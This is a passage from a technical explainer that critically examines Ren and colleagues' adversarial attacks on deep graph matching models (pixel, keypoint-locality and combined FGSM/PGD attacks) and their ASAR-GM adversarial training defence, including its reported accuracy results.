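Moving the keypoints is riskier because it can make the original matching wrong. Ren and colleagues allow each coordinate to shift by up to 8 pixels in a 256×256 image. On a small face with the eyes 8 pixels apart, the two eye keypoints could swap places, leaving the point labelled "left eye" on the right eye. A model that matches the eyes correctly would then be scored as wrong, and training on such cases would push it to rely less on the image at each keypoint. Limiting each keypoint's shift to less than half the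 distance to its nearest neighbour would avoid this, because each keypoint would stay closer to its own original position than to any other's.

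## Which attacks generate the training examples?

Ren and colleagues attack a graph matching model through both of its inputs, the images and the keypoints. Their pixel attack alters the colours of the images, and their locality attack moves the keypoints and so changes the graph built from them. Their "combo" attack does both at once. Each attack follows the gradient of the loss, either in one step (FGSM) or in several (PGD). They generate training examples with only one step, or two in one configuration, because each extra step requires another pass through the network.

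### One step of the attack

Write $c$ for the pixel values and $z$ for the keypoint coordinates, measured in pixels of the 256×256 image. The attacker runs the model on a pair of images, computes the loss $L$, and follows its gradient back to both inputs. With the budgets and step sizes that Ren and colleagues chose, one PGD step is

$$c_{t+1}=\Pi_{8/255}\left(c_t+\tfrac{2}{255}\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{c_t}L)\right)\qquad z_{t+1}=\Pi_{8}\left(z_t+2\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{z_t}L)\right)$$

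where $\Pi$ clips each number to within its budget of the original value. The pixel attack uses the first formula and leaves the keypoints alone, the locality attack uses the second and leaves the colours alone, and the combined attack uses both. A single backward pass through the network yields both gradients, so adding the locality attack to the pixel attack costs very little.

The pixel attack can change 196,608 numbers per image, while the locality attack can change only 20 when there are ten keypoints. The locality attack can move each coordinate by up to 8 pixels, so a keypoint can move 8 pixels sideways and 8 pixels up, a distance of 11.3 pixels. FGSM moves each coordinate the full 8 pixels in one step, which puts the keypoint on a corner of a 16-pixel square around its original position, unless the gradient for one of its coordinates is exactly zero. PGD moves each coordinate 2 pixels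 at a time and can also leave the keypoint inside the square.

### What moving a keypoint changes

The loss depends on a keypoint's coordinates partly because the model interpolates a feature vector at that position. The code for this step, in ThinkMatch's *Source code for src.feature_align*, part of a toolbox from the same laboratory, first converts the coordinates to the scale of the feature grid. VGG16 halves the resolution three times before the shallower of the two layers that NGMv2 uses and four times before the deeper one. A 256×256 image therefore gives a 32×32 grid with 8-pixel cells and a 16×16 grid with 16-pixel cells.

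If the columns of cells are numbered from zero, a keypoint 100 pixels from the left edge lies exactly at the centre of column 12 on the finer grid. If the attacker moves it 8 pixels to the right, it lies at the centre of column 13, and the model reads entirely different cells. On the coarser grid, the mix changes from 25% column 5 and 75% column 6 to 75% column 6 and 25% column 7. The budget is thus just large enough to replace a keypoint's fine features with those of the neighbouring column. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the image, though, so the two vectors may be quite similar. Between cell centres the vector changes linearly, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

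The coordinates also enter the graph network that processes these vectors. Lin and colleagues describe the network for their own model, whose encoder is nearly the same as NGMv2's. It replaces the vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ of each keypoint with an average over its neighbours,

$$\mathbf{u}_i'=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf{u}_j\cdot g(\mathbf{e}_{ij})$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ is the difference between the coordinates of keypoints $i$ and $j$, and $g$ is a learned function. Moving keypoints can change the vectors, the coordinate differences and the set of neighbours. If every keypoint in an image moves by the same amount, only the vectors change. To change the differences as well, the attacker has to move keypoints relative to each other, and two that move in opposite directions can change their horizontal distance by 16 pixels.

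The set of neighbours changes abruptly as keypoints move. Suppose four keypoints mark the corners of a television screen, and three of them lie at (100, 100), (140, 100) and (100, 130). If the fourth lies at (143, 133), it is outside the circle through the other three, and Delaunay triangulation draws the diagonal from (140, 100) to (100, 130). Moving the fourth corner by 6 pixels in each coordinate, to (137, 127), puts it inside the circle, and the triangulation draws the other diagonal instead. The corners of an exact rectangle all lie on one circle, so for a screen photographed from the front, a tiny movement can change which diagonal the graph contains.

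Losing an edge removes all its affinities with the edges of the other graph, which can number up to 24 when there are ten keypoints. If the other image keeps the corresponding diagonal, the true matching loses that pair's affinity. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, because the set of neighbours stays constant until the jump occurs. An attack that follows the gradient therefore changes the graph only as a side effect of moving keypoints for other reasons. It can also produce only the triangulations within reach of an 8-pixel shift, whereas *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) perturbs the structure of graphs directly, without images.

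Ren and colleagues separate these effects with three variants of the locality attack:

- "Location" moves the keypoints but keeps the original graph.
- "Structure" rebuilds the graph as if the keypoints had moved, but leaves the keypoints themselves in place, so the model still reads its features at the right positions.
- "Both" moves the keypoints and rebuilds the graph, which is the full locality attack.

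They also trained models on random versions of the three, as a control for the adversarial ones.

### How much damage the attacks do

NGMv2 correctly matches 80.4% of keypoints on unattacked images. One-step attacks reduce this to 64.47% when they move the keypoints, 36.97% when they change the pixels, and 33.51% when they do both. Moving the keypoints alone lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points, even though it changes only a few dozen numbers. Adding it to the pixel attack lowers accuracy by only about 3.5 points more.

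Running the attacks for more steps makes little difference. After 50 steps, NGMv2's accuracy is 23.94% under the pixel attack and 21.46% under the combined attack. Ren and colleagues report that PCA-GM's accuracy starts at 64.78% and falls after 20 steps to 14.04% under the pixel attack, 31.47% under the locality attack, and 12.56% under both together.

PCA-GM has little accuracy left to lose at that point. A random permutation gets one keypoint right on average, however many there are, so chance accuracy is 10% for ten keypoints and between 4% and 17% over the range in Pascal VOC. NGMv2 is still above that level, so this doesn't fully explain its result. Another possible reason, at least for the one-step attack, is that the attacker computes the pixel changes for the original keypoint positions, and these changes may be less effective once the keypoints have moved. Moving the keypoints matters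 more once training has made a model resistant to pixel attacks.

The effect appears much larger in the ten example pairs tabulated earlier. In the pair of horses, NGMv2 matches 8 of 10 keypoints correctly without an attack, 4 with the pixel attack and none with the combined attack. Over all ten pairs, adding the locality attack lowers accuracy by another 18 percentage points, about five times the difference in the one-step test results. The results for the whole test set are more reliable because ten pairs is a small sample.

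Even those results are uncertain by a few points. Another table in the same supplement lists PCA-GM at 9.8% after a 20-step pixel attack, instead of 14.04%, and Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference there. This difference is larger than the 1.5-point gap between the pixel attack and the combined attack on PCA-GM.

PGD also does not find the worst perturbation. Under the PGD pixel attack, NGMv2's accuracy falls only from 24.37% at 20 steps to 23.94% at 50, while the targeted attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner brings it down to 2.31% in 20 steps. That is well below chance for most numbers of keypoints, so the attack must be steering the model towards wrong matches rather than just making its matches random.

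### Which part of the model breaks

Ren and colleagues ran their separate test of node and edge affinities with all three one-step attacks, not only the pixel attack. These are the results for undefended NGMv2:

| Affinities computed from the attacked input | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node affinities only | 56.1% | 70.9% | 55.43% |
| Edge affinities only | 40.39% | 69.49% | 37.4% |
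| Both | 36.97% | 64.47% | 33.51% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the edge affinities are more vulnerable than the node affinities. Their results support this under every attack, but the difference is large only when the attack changes the pixels. Under the pixel attack, giving the model clean edge affinities recovers 19 points of accuracy, while giving it clean node affinities recovers only 3. Under the locality attack, the gains are 6 and 5 points, so the two are about equally vulnerable.

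Their suspicion that the edges have more influence on the graph neural network is only a conjecture. They did not test it, but the design of the network makes it plausible. In the association graph, where every vertex is a candidate match, Wang and colleagues give each vertex $p$ a vector $\mathbf{v}_p$, and every layer of the network updates it from the linked vertices $q$:

$$\mathbf{v}_p\;\leftarrow\;\frac{1}{d_p}\sum_{q}W_{pq}\,f(\mathbf{v}_q)+h(\mathbf{v}_p)$$

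Here $W_{pq}$ is the edge affinity between the two candidate matches, $d_p$ is the number of links at $p$, and $f$ and $h$ are small learned networks. Before the first layer, $\mathbf{v}_p$ is the node affinity of $p$. (This formula omits a component that adds a provisional matching to each layer's output.) The node affinities are used only as starting values, but every layer uses the edge affinities, so an error in the edge affinities can spread at each layer.

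That can't be the whole explanation, because the edges would then also be clearly weaker under the locality attack, and they are not. The locality attack may disturb the edge affinities less. Checking this would require measuring how far each attack moves the two sets of affinities, as well as comparing accuracies.

A different explanation is that edge affinities collect more errors before they reach the graph network. In the original version of the model, Wang and colleagues form an edge's vector by joining the vectors of its two endpoints. An edge affinity therefore depends on four keypoints, two in each image, while a node affinity depends on two. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that when an annotator misplaces a keypoint, the error also corrupts the edges attached to it.

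The comparison is open to doubt because the description in the supplement fits two procedures. Ren and colleagues may have computed one perturbation against the whole model and then used it for one set of affinities at a time, or they may have aimed a separate perturbation at each set. If they used a single perturbation, the edges could look weaker only because damaging them was the quickest way to raise the loss. An attack aimed only at the node affinities might then do more harm than the table shows.

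The division into nodes and edges also differs from the division into location and structure. NGMv2 passes its keypoint vectors through the graph before comparing them, so rebuilding the graph changes the node affinities as well as the edge affinities. The 70.9% in the table includes the change in node affinities.

### What a moved keypoint stands for

An attacker can alter pixels by editing an image before submitting it. Moved keypoints are harder to interpret as an attack. People marked the keypoints in the benchmarks, so an attacker would need access to the stored coordinates to move them. Someone with that access could do far more damage than an 8-pixel shift would.

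The shift could represent an annotator's error. *Deep Graph Matching under Quadratic Constraint* (2021) describes the standard preparation, which crops each object to its bounding box and rescales the crop to 256×256 pixels. The size of the shift is therefore relative to the object, not the photograph. A shift of eight pixels is about 3% of the object's width or height, which is 32 pixels in the photograph for an object 1,024 pixels wide and 2 pixels for one 64 pixels wide.

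An error of that size is not extreme. To simulate bad annotations, Lin and colleagues moved the chosen keypoints in a random direction by 10% to 20% of the bounding box. That would be 26 to 51 pixels in a 256×256 crop, compared with at most 11.3 for the locality attack. They chose this range for an experiment rather than measuring it from real mistakes, so it gives only a rough idea of what is realistic.

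The direction of the shifts is much less realistic. The attack can move every keypoint in whichever direction raises the loss, while annotators misplace some keypoints, in directions unrelated to the model's gradient. An 8-pixel shift also can't imitate an annotator who confuses one keypoint with another, unless the two are close together.

The locality attack is more plausible when a detector supplies the keypoints, because anyone who can alter the pixels may be able to influence the detector. *Body Shape Privacy in Images* (2019) shows this for a detector of human body joints. Small changes to the image lowered the detector's confidence in a joint or created a false joint, and combining the two could swap a pair of joints. Perturbing only the area around the joint worked better than perturbing the whole image. The head and shoulders were the hardest to remove, and wrists were the easiest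 to create.

*A survey on Kornia* (2020), which covers a software library for differentiable computer vision, includes an attack that gives the attacker more control. The attacker chooses two images that don't match and a geometric mapping between them, then alters the images until a standard matching program finds a fair number of matches that agree with the mapping. This requires the detector to respond at particular locations and the image patches around those locations to look alike.

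*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) studies attacks on a system that tracks a camera's position by matching keypoints between successive video frames. On clean frames, the detector found keypoints along the outlines of objects. Adversarial noise that differed in every frame moved the keypoints to positions the attacker did not choose, including clusters in otherwise flat areas, and matching became less effective.

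These results make it likely that an attacker can move detected keypoints, but doing so may require changing pixel values by more than 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of the attacks on camera tracking had a budget of about 38/255, and the attacks on body joints changed pixels by a root mean square of roughly 31/255. When a detector finds the keypoints, the attacker also can't choose the colours and keypoint positions independently, since the same altered pixels determine both. The combined attack lets the attacker choose them independently, so it probably overstates what someone who controls only the image could do. It provides demanding training examples, but its results are a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would fail.

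No attacks from 2025 or 2026 appear to be designed specifically for visual graph matching. The work on camera tracking is one of the closest. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) uses keypoint graphs for defence. It connects keypoints from SIFT, a hand-designed detector, in a graph neural network and adds the resulting features to an image classifier, on the idea that local structure around such keypoints survives pixel changes. The pixel attack on NGMv2 did the most damage through the edges, but NGMv2 compares learned features, so this result does not apply directly to SIFT.

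## How is a graph matching model adversarially trained?

Ren and colleagues trained some graph matching models on altered pixels and others on moved keypoints. Their own defence, ASAR-GM, also adds a loss term for keypoints that look alike. All of these methods follow the same procedure, which adds an attack to every training step.

### One training step

Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $c$ for the pixel values of an image pair and $z$ for its keypoint coordinates.

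1. Draw two images of the same class, keep the keypoints visible in both, and triangulate each set to get the two graphs.
2. Run the model and compute the permutation loss $L_{perm}(\theta;c,z)$.
3. Hold $\theta$ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $c$, $z$ or both.
4. Change the pixels, the coordinates or both, within the budget. If the coordinates moved, triangulate again. For a multi-step attack, repeat steps 2 to 4 on the altered pair.
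5. Run the model on the altered pair $(c',z')$ and compute the permutation loss against the original true matching.
6. Add the regulariser, if there is one.
7. Compute the gradient with respect to $\theta$ and update the weights.

The update therefore lowers

$$L_{perm}(\theta;c',z')+\beta R$$

where $R$ is the regulariser and $\beta$ its weight. Setting $\beta=0$ gives plain adversarial training, and skipping steps 3 and 4 as well gives ordinary training.

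Step 7 treats the altered $c'$ and $z'$ as fixed numbers, although they depend on the weights because the attack followed the network's gradient. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the attack has found the worst permitted perturbation, lowering the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here. A one-step attack rarely finds the worst perturbation, and the theorem assumes a smooth loss, but this loss jumps whenever a moved keypoint changes the triangulation. Image classifiers also violate the smoothness assumption, though more mildly, and adversarial training still works on them.

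The attack can use a different loss from the training. Zhao and colleagues write the general algorithm with a separate loss, label and network for the attack. In graph matching, the attack could push the output toward a particular wrong permutation, such as the one with the second-highest score, while step 5 still compares the output with the true permutation.

Another choice is whether to train on the unaltered pair too. Goodfellow and colleagues included unaltered examples in training, but Mądry and colleagues did not. Including the unaltered pair adds little computation, because the backward pass in step 3 can also compute the gradient of that pair's loss with respect to the weights.

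### Pixel training and locality training

Pixel adversarial training changes only the colours in step 4. The keypoints stay where the annotator put them, and the edges stay the same. The network learns to produce usable features from altered images, but it never trains on a graph with wrong edges.

Locality adversarial training changes only the keypoint coordinates, which often changes the triangulation too, and keeps the label the same. To lower its loss on these pairs, the model has to rely less on any single edge and on exact keypoint positions.

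Locality training can take less compute than pixel training. VGG16 processes only the pixels, so its feature grids stay the same when keypoints move. A program can compute the grids once per pair, read them at the new positions, and rerun only the later parts of the model. The gradient for the attack can also stop at the interpolation step, without going back through VGG16. Pixel training has to rerun the whole convolutional network for every altered image. Both methods still need a full backward pass in step 7 if VGG16 is being trained.

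ASAR-GM also moves keypoints during training. Ren and colleagues attribute its effect on unattacked images to the variety of graphs these movements produce. In the method's name, "structure aware" fits this use of altered graphs, and "appearance aware" refers to the regulariser.

### The appearance-aware regulariser

An attacker can exploit keypoints that look alike. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which works on graphs without images, makes nodes hard to distinguish from their neighbours. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching*, then proposed a defence that reduces the interference from similar neighbours of the attacked nodes. (The first author is a different Ren, and the team overlaps with the one that designed the attack.)

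The appearance-aware regulariser (AAR) applies a related idea to images. Ren and colleagues designed it to help the model tell apart similar-looking keypoints in the two graphs that it is likely to confuse, such as the left ear of one dog and the right ear of another. It does not target an ear and a paw, which look different, or the two left ears, which are a true match and should have a high affinity. Ren and colleagues call the AAR orthogonal to adversarial training, meaning that it addresses a separate part of the problem and can be added to an attack-based method.

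Why adversarial training might need this help is easiest to see with two keypoints per image. There the permutation loss depends only on the matching margin $g$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL_{perm}}{dg}=-\frac{2}{\tau}(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the weight on each true match. The training signal that widens the margin is proportional to $1-p$, so it fades as the model becomes confident. At $p=0.99$ it is a fiftieth of its strength at $p=0.5$. With PCA-GM's $\tau$ of 0.005, a margin of just 0.046 is enough to reach $p=0.99$, so ordinary training has little reason to separate two lookalikes much further than that. If an attack lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.6, the signal becomes 40 times stronger, and training widens the margin again.

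This works only if the attack reaches the lookalikes, and an attack on the permutation loss can use its budget on keypoints that are already mismatched. If one confusable pair is wrong, with $p=0.1$, and another is right, with $p=0.9$, the wrong pair contributes nine times as much to the attacker's gradient. Many pixels affect both pairs, because one cell of VGG16's finer grid depends on an image patch 76 pixels wide, and one cell of the coarser grid on a patch 132 pixels wide. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of the total gradient, so where the two pairs' gradients have opposite signs, the wrong pair's gradient usually determines the direction. The attack on the correct pair is then weaker than the budget allows, and the training step does little to separate that pair.

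A regulariser that selects lookalikes directly would act on both pairs, whatever the attack did. This is a plausible argument for the AAR, but Ren and colleagues do not test it in their supplement.

A similar idea appears in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Training often uses triplets of an image, a similar one and a different one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) speculates that how triplets are chosen is a key influence on adversarial training, because it changes the expected loss even before any attack. Choosing which keypoints to regularise could matter for the same reason.

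BBGM's training margin, by contrast, applies equally to all true matches. *Graph Context Attention Networks for Size Varied Deep Graph Matching* (2022) describes a cost margin loss as comparatively robust to distribution shifts, which are differences between the training data and the data the model is later used on. With a uniform margin, nobody needs to define which keypoints look alike, but the AAR can concentrate on the few that do.

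Ren and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.5 for every training example. The regulariser's influence relative to the permutation loss also depends on the size of the two terms, so it is not necessarily 1.5 times as great.

### Three configurations and their cost

Ren and colleagues tested ASAR-GM in three configurations. Configurations 1 and 2 use FGSM to create the training examples, and configuration 3 uses PGD-2 for greater robustness. The implementation notes in the supplement describe no difference between configurations 1 and 2. According to these notes, the whole defence uses the same $\beta$, and the remaining settings come from the official version of NGMv2.

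| Training method | Attack during training | Regulariser | Backward passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 1 |
| One-step adversarial training | FGSM | none | 2 |
| ASAR-GM, configurations 1 and 2 | FGSM | AAR | 2 |
| ASAR-GM, configuration 3 | PGD-2 | AAR | 3 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | PGD-10 | none | 11 |

In configurations 1 and 2, the attack and the regulariser (AAR) share one extra backward pass per batch. By this count, training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and less than a fifth of what ten-step adversarial training takes. Ren and colleagues conclude that their defence takes less time than PGD training and gives better accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Their claim about time is based on the number of passes, and the supplement lists no measured running times. The forward passes, the triangulation and the selection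 of lookalikes also take time, though probably not enough to change the comparison with ten-step training.

It is less clear how much stronger the two-step attack, PGD-2, is. If configuration 3 starts from unperturbed inputs and uses the same step sizes as Ren and colleagues' PGD test attacks, it can change a pixel value by at most 4/255 and a coordinate by at most 4 pixels, which is half the budget that FGSM uses in full. PGD-2 recomputes the gradient after the first step, so its direction is more accurate, but its examples could still be milder than FGSM's. Larger steps or a random starting point would let it reach the limit.

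Milder adversarial examples may be no worse for training than stronger ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* conjectures that the best training attack raises the loss to an intermediate level, between that of the unattacked examples and the theoretical maximum. This may also hold for graph matching, which compares learned feature vectors as metric learning does, but graph matching may behave differently.

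### What the regulariser adds

The closest thing to a test of the AAR on its own is an experiment with PCA-GM. Ren and colleagues compared a model trained with one-step pixel attacks against one they label "AAR", and attacked both for 20 steps:

| PCA-GM trained with | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel adversarial training | 54.15% | 36.73% | 36.48% |
| AAR | 56.77% | 46.10% | 44.20% |

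The AAR model is better in every column and is also more accurate on unattacked images. Its lead is 2.6 percentage points under the pixel attack, 9.4 under the locality attack and 7.7 under the combined attack.

It's unclear how much of this comes from the regulariser, because the AAR model's label doesn't identify the attack used to generate its training examples. If those examples included moved keypoints, they could account for much of the lead in the last two columns, since PCA-GM trained with the locality attack and no regulariser reaches 51.1% under that attack, compared with 46.10% for the AAR model. If the AAR model was trained only on altered pixels, its lead under the locality attack is more impressive, because it would mean that separating lookalikes also helps when keypoints move.

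The pixel column is less affected by this problem, but the lead there is smaller than the unexplained gap between the supplement's two figures for the undefended PCA-GM. In the same comparison on NGMv2, ASAR-GM barely leads pixel adversarial training, at 70.58% against 70.5%. The AAR may therefore add little protection against pixel attacks once a model has trained on them.

### Configuration 1 under one-step attacks

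For configuration 1, Ren and colleagues repeated their separate test of node and edge affinities on NGMv2. The last row shows the undefended model for comparison.

| Affinities computed from the attacked input | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node affinities only | 78.73% | 77.12% | 75.48% |
| Edge affinities only | 73.84% | 75.52% | 69.61% |
| Both | 73.50% | 73.43% | 67.42% |
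| Both, undefended NGMv2 | 36.97% | 64.47% | 33.51% |

The combined attack makes NGMv2 mismatch about two thirds of the keypoints without the defence and about a third with it. Configuration 1 matches 81.14% of keypoints on unattacked images. The pixel attack lowers its accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 43.4 for the undefended model. The defence helps proportionally less against the locality attack, which moves the keypoints and lowers accuracy by 15.9 points without the defence and 7.7 with it.

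Pixel changes and keypoint movements now do about equal damage to configuration 1. Together they lower its result by 13.7 points, close to the 15.3-point sum of their separate losses. Adding the locality attack to the pixel attack makes configuration 1 lose another 6.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the undefended model. Testing configuration 1 with pixel attacks alone would miss nearly half of the damage that the combined attack can do.

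The edges remain weaker than the nodes. When only the edge affinities come from images with attacked pixels, accuracy is 73.84%, and attacking the node affinities too lowers it by only another 0.34 points. The defence removes about 90% of the damage that the pixel attack does through the nodes alone, and about 82% through the edges alone. The supplement doesn't give this breakdown for a model trained without the AAR, so the stronger nodes could be due to either the AAR, which acts on the appearance of keypoints, or the training examples.

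Configuration 1 also uses this kind of attack in training, with one step based on the gradient at the original input. The method should therefore at least perform well against these attacks.

### The risk in training with a single step

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. A one-step test doesn't reveal this because the network's accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises.

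FGSM looks at the slope of the loss at the original image and then jumps to the edge of the budget. Suppose that moving every pixel value by $s/255$ in the direction FGSM picks raises the loss by

$$\frac{s(8-s)}{16}$$

The slope at $s=0$ is positive, so FGSM takes a single step to $s=8$, where the loss is no higher than at the start. The loss is higher by 1 at $s=4$, which PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches in two steps, but training on the FGSM example does not penalize this increase. During FGSM training, the network's loss can take on this shape, which lowers the training loss without making the network any harder to attack.

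The two-step attack in configuration 3 may therefore have an advantage even if it covers only half the budget. In this example, it would find the peak, and training would then flatten it. A two-step attack could still miss a peak that lies elsewhere or that takes several changes of direction to reach.

The PCA-GM experiment provides the clearest evidence on catastrophic overfitting in graph matching, which evidently did not occur in that run. The model trained with one-step pixel attacks keeps 54.15% accuracy under a 20-step pixel attack, only 0.3 points less than on unattacked images. Catastrophic overfitting would have lowered its accuracy towards the undefended model's 14.04%.

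A drop of 0.3 points is surprisingly small, though. It could mean that the training worked very well, or that the permutation loss has become too flat for PGD to find effective perturbations. PCA-GM's small $\tau$ makes a flat loss plausible, and the supplement doesn't include a targeted attack on this trained model.

The evidence for configuration 1 is weaker. The one-step results above can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, since a model with that problem would also score well on one-step attacks. The supplement also reports multi-step attacks on a model labelled "ASAR-GM", but that is probably a different configuration. It scores 69.6% under a 50-step combined attack, while configuration 1 scores 67.42% under a single step, and the longer attack should lower the same model's score further.

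Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to vary the examples in one-step training. The simplest adds random noise within the budget before computing the gradient. For keypoints, this also changes the triangulation, so the attack starts from a slightly different graph each time. Other methods start from a perturbation saved from the previous batch, or from the last time the same image appeared. Saved perturbations suit classifiers better than graph matching models, because in graph matching an image is usually paired with a different image the next time it appears.

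Whatever the starting point, people training a model this way can check for a collapse by running a multi-step attack on a few held-out pairs after each pass through the training data. A sudden drop in accuracy against this attack, while accuracy against FGSM holds steady, is the sign to stop training and return to earlier weights.

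## Does adversarial training help or hurt accuracy on unattacked images?

The effect depends on what the attack changes during training. When Ren and colleagues trained PCA-GM on altered pixels, its accuracy on unattacked images fell by about ten percentage points, but training it on moved keypoints raised that accuracy slightly. Their full defence also slightly improved NGMv2's accuracy on unattacked images.

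| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-GM | ordinary | 64.78% | |
| PCA-GM | pixel adversarial training | 54.45% | −10.33 |
| PCA-GM | locality adversarial training | 66.17% | +1.39 |
| PCA-GM | AAR | 60.85% | −3.93 |
| NGMv2 | ordinary | 80.4% | |
| NGMv2 | ASAR-GM, configuration 1 | 81.14% | +0.74 |
| NGMv2 | random noise, "location" | 70.91% | −9.49 |
| NGMv2 | random noise, "structure" | 79.02% | −1.38 |
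| NGMv2 | random noise, "both" | 80.43% | +0.03 |

Adversarial training on perturbed pixels gives PCA-GM almost 30% more wrong matches on unattacked images. The model trained with the appearance-aware regulariser (AAR) avoids more than half of that increase but is still less accurate than an undefended model. Someone who expects no attacks therefore has no reason to use either kind of training.

The gain for NGMv2 is harder to interpret because the supplement doesn't specify whether configuration 1 alters pixels during training. If it only moves keypoints, the result agrees with that of locality training on PCA-GM. If it also alters pixels, something about NGMv2 or the regulariser prevents the large loss seen in PCA-GM. NGMv2's clean accuracy after plain pixel training would help settle this, but the supplement omits it. The plainly pixel-trained model's accuracy under a black-box attack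 is 71.33%, so its clean accuracy is presumably at least that high, but the training could still have lowered it by as much as nine points.

### The most accurate configuration is probably not the most robust

The supplement gives clean accuracy only for Configuration 1. Later comparisons seem to use the same model. Lin and colleagues list the defence at 81.1% on Pascal VOC, and the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *graph matching on pascal voc* lists it at 81.15%.

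The 69.6% under a 50-step combined attack probably comes from a different configuration than the 81.1%, perhaps configuration 3, so quoting the two together would make the defence look better than any one model has been shown to be. The more robust model is 73.23% accurate under a black-box attack. Its clean accuracy could be anywhere from seven points below undefended NGMv2 to slightly above it.

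### Is a gain of less than one point real?

The supplement gives one number per model, without repeated runs or a measure of spread. Training the same network twice gives slightly different accuracies, so a gain of 0.74 points could be partly due to chance.

Published results for other models suggest how much accuracy varies by chance. *Contrastive General Graph Matching with Adaptive Augmentation Sampling* (2024) reports spreads of 0.1 to 0.4 points for GANN-GM, a matching model that learns without labels. If both NGMv2 figures had a standard deviation of 0.4, their difference would have one of 0.57, and a gain of 0.74 would be unremarkable. COMMON, a model from Lin and colleagues, is a closer comparison because its encoder is nearly the same as NGMv2's, and its accuracy seems to vary less. They trained it on Pascal VOC with nine nonzero settings of a parameter that turned out to matter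 little, and the accuracies ranged from 82.34% to 82.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If NGMv2's results varied that little, a gain of 0.74 points would be well outside what chance produces. However, COMMON may train more stably than NGMv2, and if the nine runs shared a random seed, they would differ less than independent runs.

The baselines are also uncertain. ThinkLab lists undefended NGMv2 at 80.1%, not 80.4%, which would raise the gain to one point. For PCA-GM, ThinkLab's figure of 64.78% matches the one Ren and colleagues use, so they may have taken it from the benchmark instead of training the baseline alongside their own models. The 2019 paper that introduced PCA-GM reported 63.8%. A different implementation apparently changed accuracy by about a point, while locality training changed it by only 1.39 points.

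The per-class results make luck a less likely explanation. In Lin and colleagues' tables, the defended model beats NGMv2 on 15 of the 20 Pascal VOC classes. If each class were a coin flip, 15 or more wins would happen about 2% of the time. The largest gains are on chairs (3.4 points) and bicycles (3.1), and the largest losses are 1.3 points, on tables and motorbikes. On SPair-71k, the defended model wins on 17 of 18 classes and averages 83.1%, compared with 80.2% for NGMv2. Part of that larger gain may come from a weak baseline, since BBGM, which uses the same feature extractor as NGMv2, reaches 82.1% on SPair-71k without attacks in training.

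On a third dataset, Willow Object Class, the defence lowers clean accuracy instead. The dataset has 256 images in five classes, each with ten landmarks. Undefended NGMv2 matches 97.5% of the landmarks correctly and the defended model 94.2%, so the error rate more than doubles, from 2.5% to 5.8%. Most of the drop comes from ducks, where accuracy falls from 93.4% to 84.0%. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this result, and it is unclear which configuration produced it. It still rules out any general claim that this defence improves clean accuracy.

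### Do moved keypoints act as extra training data?

Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of graphs that result from moving the keypoints, which would make the locality attack a form of data augmentation. They recommend this use in their abstract, even to users who care only about ordinary images.

Ren and colleagues tested whether variety alone is enough by training NGMv2 with random noise in place of the attack, using the three variants in the table above. They conclude that random noise "even harms" generalization, while adversarial movements improve it.

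Their numbers support only part of this. Noise on the location alone or the structure alone does lower accuracy. But the full locality attack moves the keypoints and rebuilds the graph, so it should be compared with the model that has noise on both, which scores 80.43%, the same as the baseline. Random movement of the kind the attack uses neither hurt nor helped accuracy, which weakens the idea that varied graphs are useful in themselves.

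The other two controls are puzzling. Moving the keypoints while keeping the old graph ("location") lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, and rebuilding the graph without moving the keypoints ("structure") lowers it by 1.4, yet doing both at once doesn't lower it at all. This may be because the edges in an ordinary test image are always the triangulation of the points, and only "both" preserves this relation during training. However, "structure" also breaks the relation and loses far less accuracy than "location" does. With one run per variant, a failed training run could also explain the 70.91% for "location".

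The comparison between random and adversarial movement has two further weaknesses. The supplement doesn't state which distribution Ren and colleagues used for the random noise, and the two kinds of movement may have differed in size. FGSM moves nearly every coordinate by the full 8 pixels, whereas uniform noise between −8 and 8 would move each coordinate by only 4 pixels on average. Adversarial movements may have helped because they were larger, not because they followed the gradient.

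Configuration 1 also includes the regulariser, while the random-noise models don't. The 0.71-point difference between 81.14% and 80.43% could therefore come from the direction of the movements, their size, the regulariser, or altered pixels if configuration 1 uses them. A fair test would require training one model three ways: normally, with random movements, and with adversarial movements of the same size, all without the regulariser. The supplement reports adversarial training without the regulariser only for PCA-GM, and training with random movements only for NGMv2.

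The defended model's loss of accuracy on Willow also counts against the augmentation explanation. Extra variety should help most when training images are scarce, and the standard Willow protocol uses only 20 images of each class, compared with an average of 351 on Pascal VOC.

SPair-71k labels image pairs easy, medium or hard by how much the viewpoint changes. The defended model beats BBGM by 1.8 points on easy pairs and 0.2 on medium pairs, but trails it by 1.1 on hard pairs. An 8-pixel shift doesn't resemble a large change in viewpoint, so this kind of augmentation could plausibly help with easy pairs and do little for hard ones.

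### The trade-off in image classifiers

Making image classifiers more robust to attacks often reduces their accuracy on unattacked images, though Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier was an exception. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and Zhao and colleagues still considered this an open problem in 2024.

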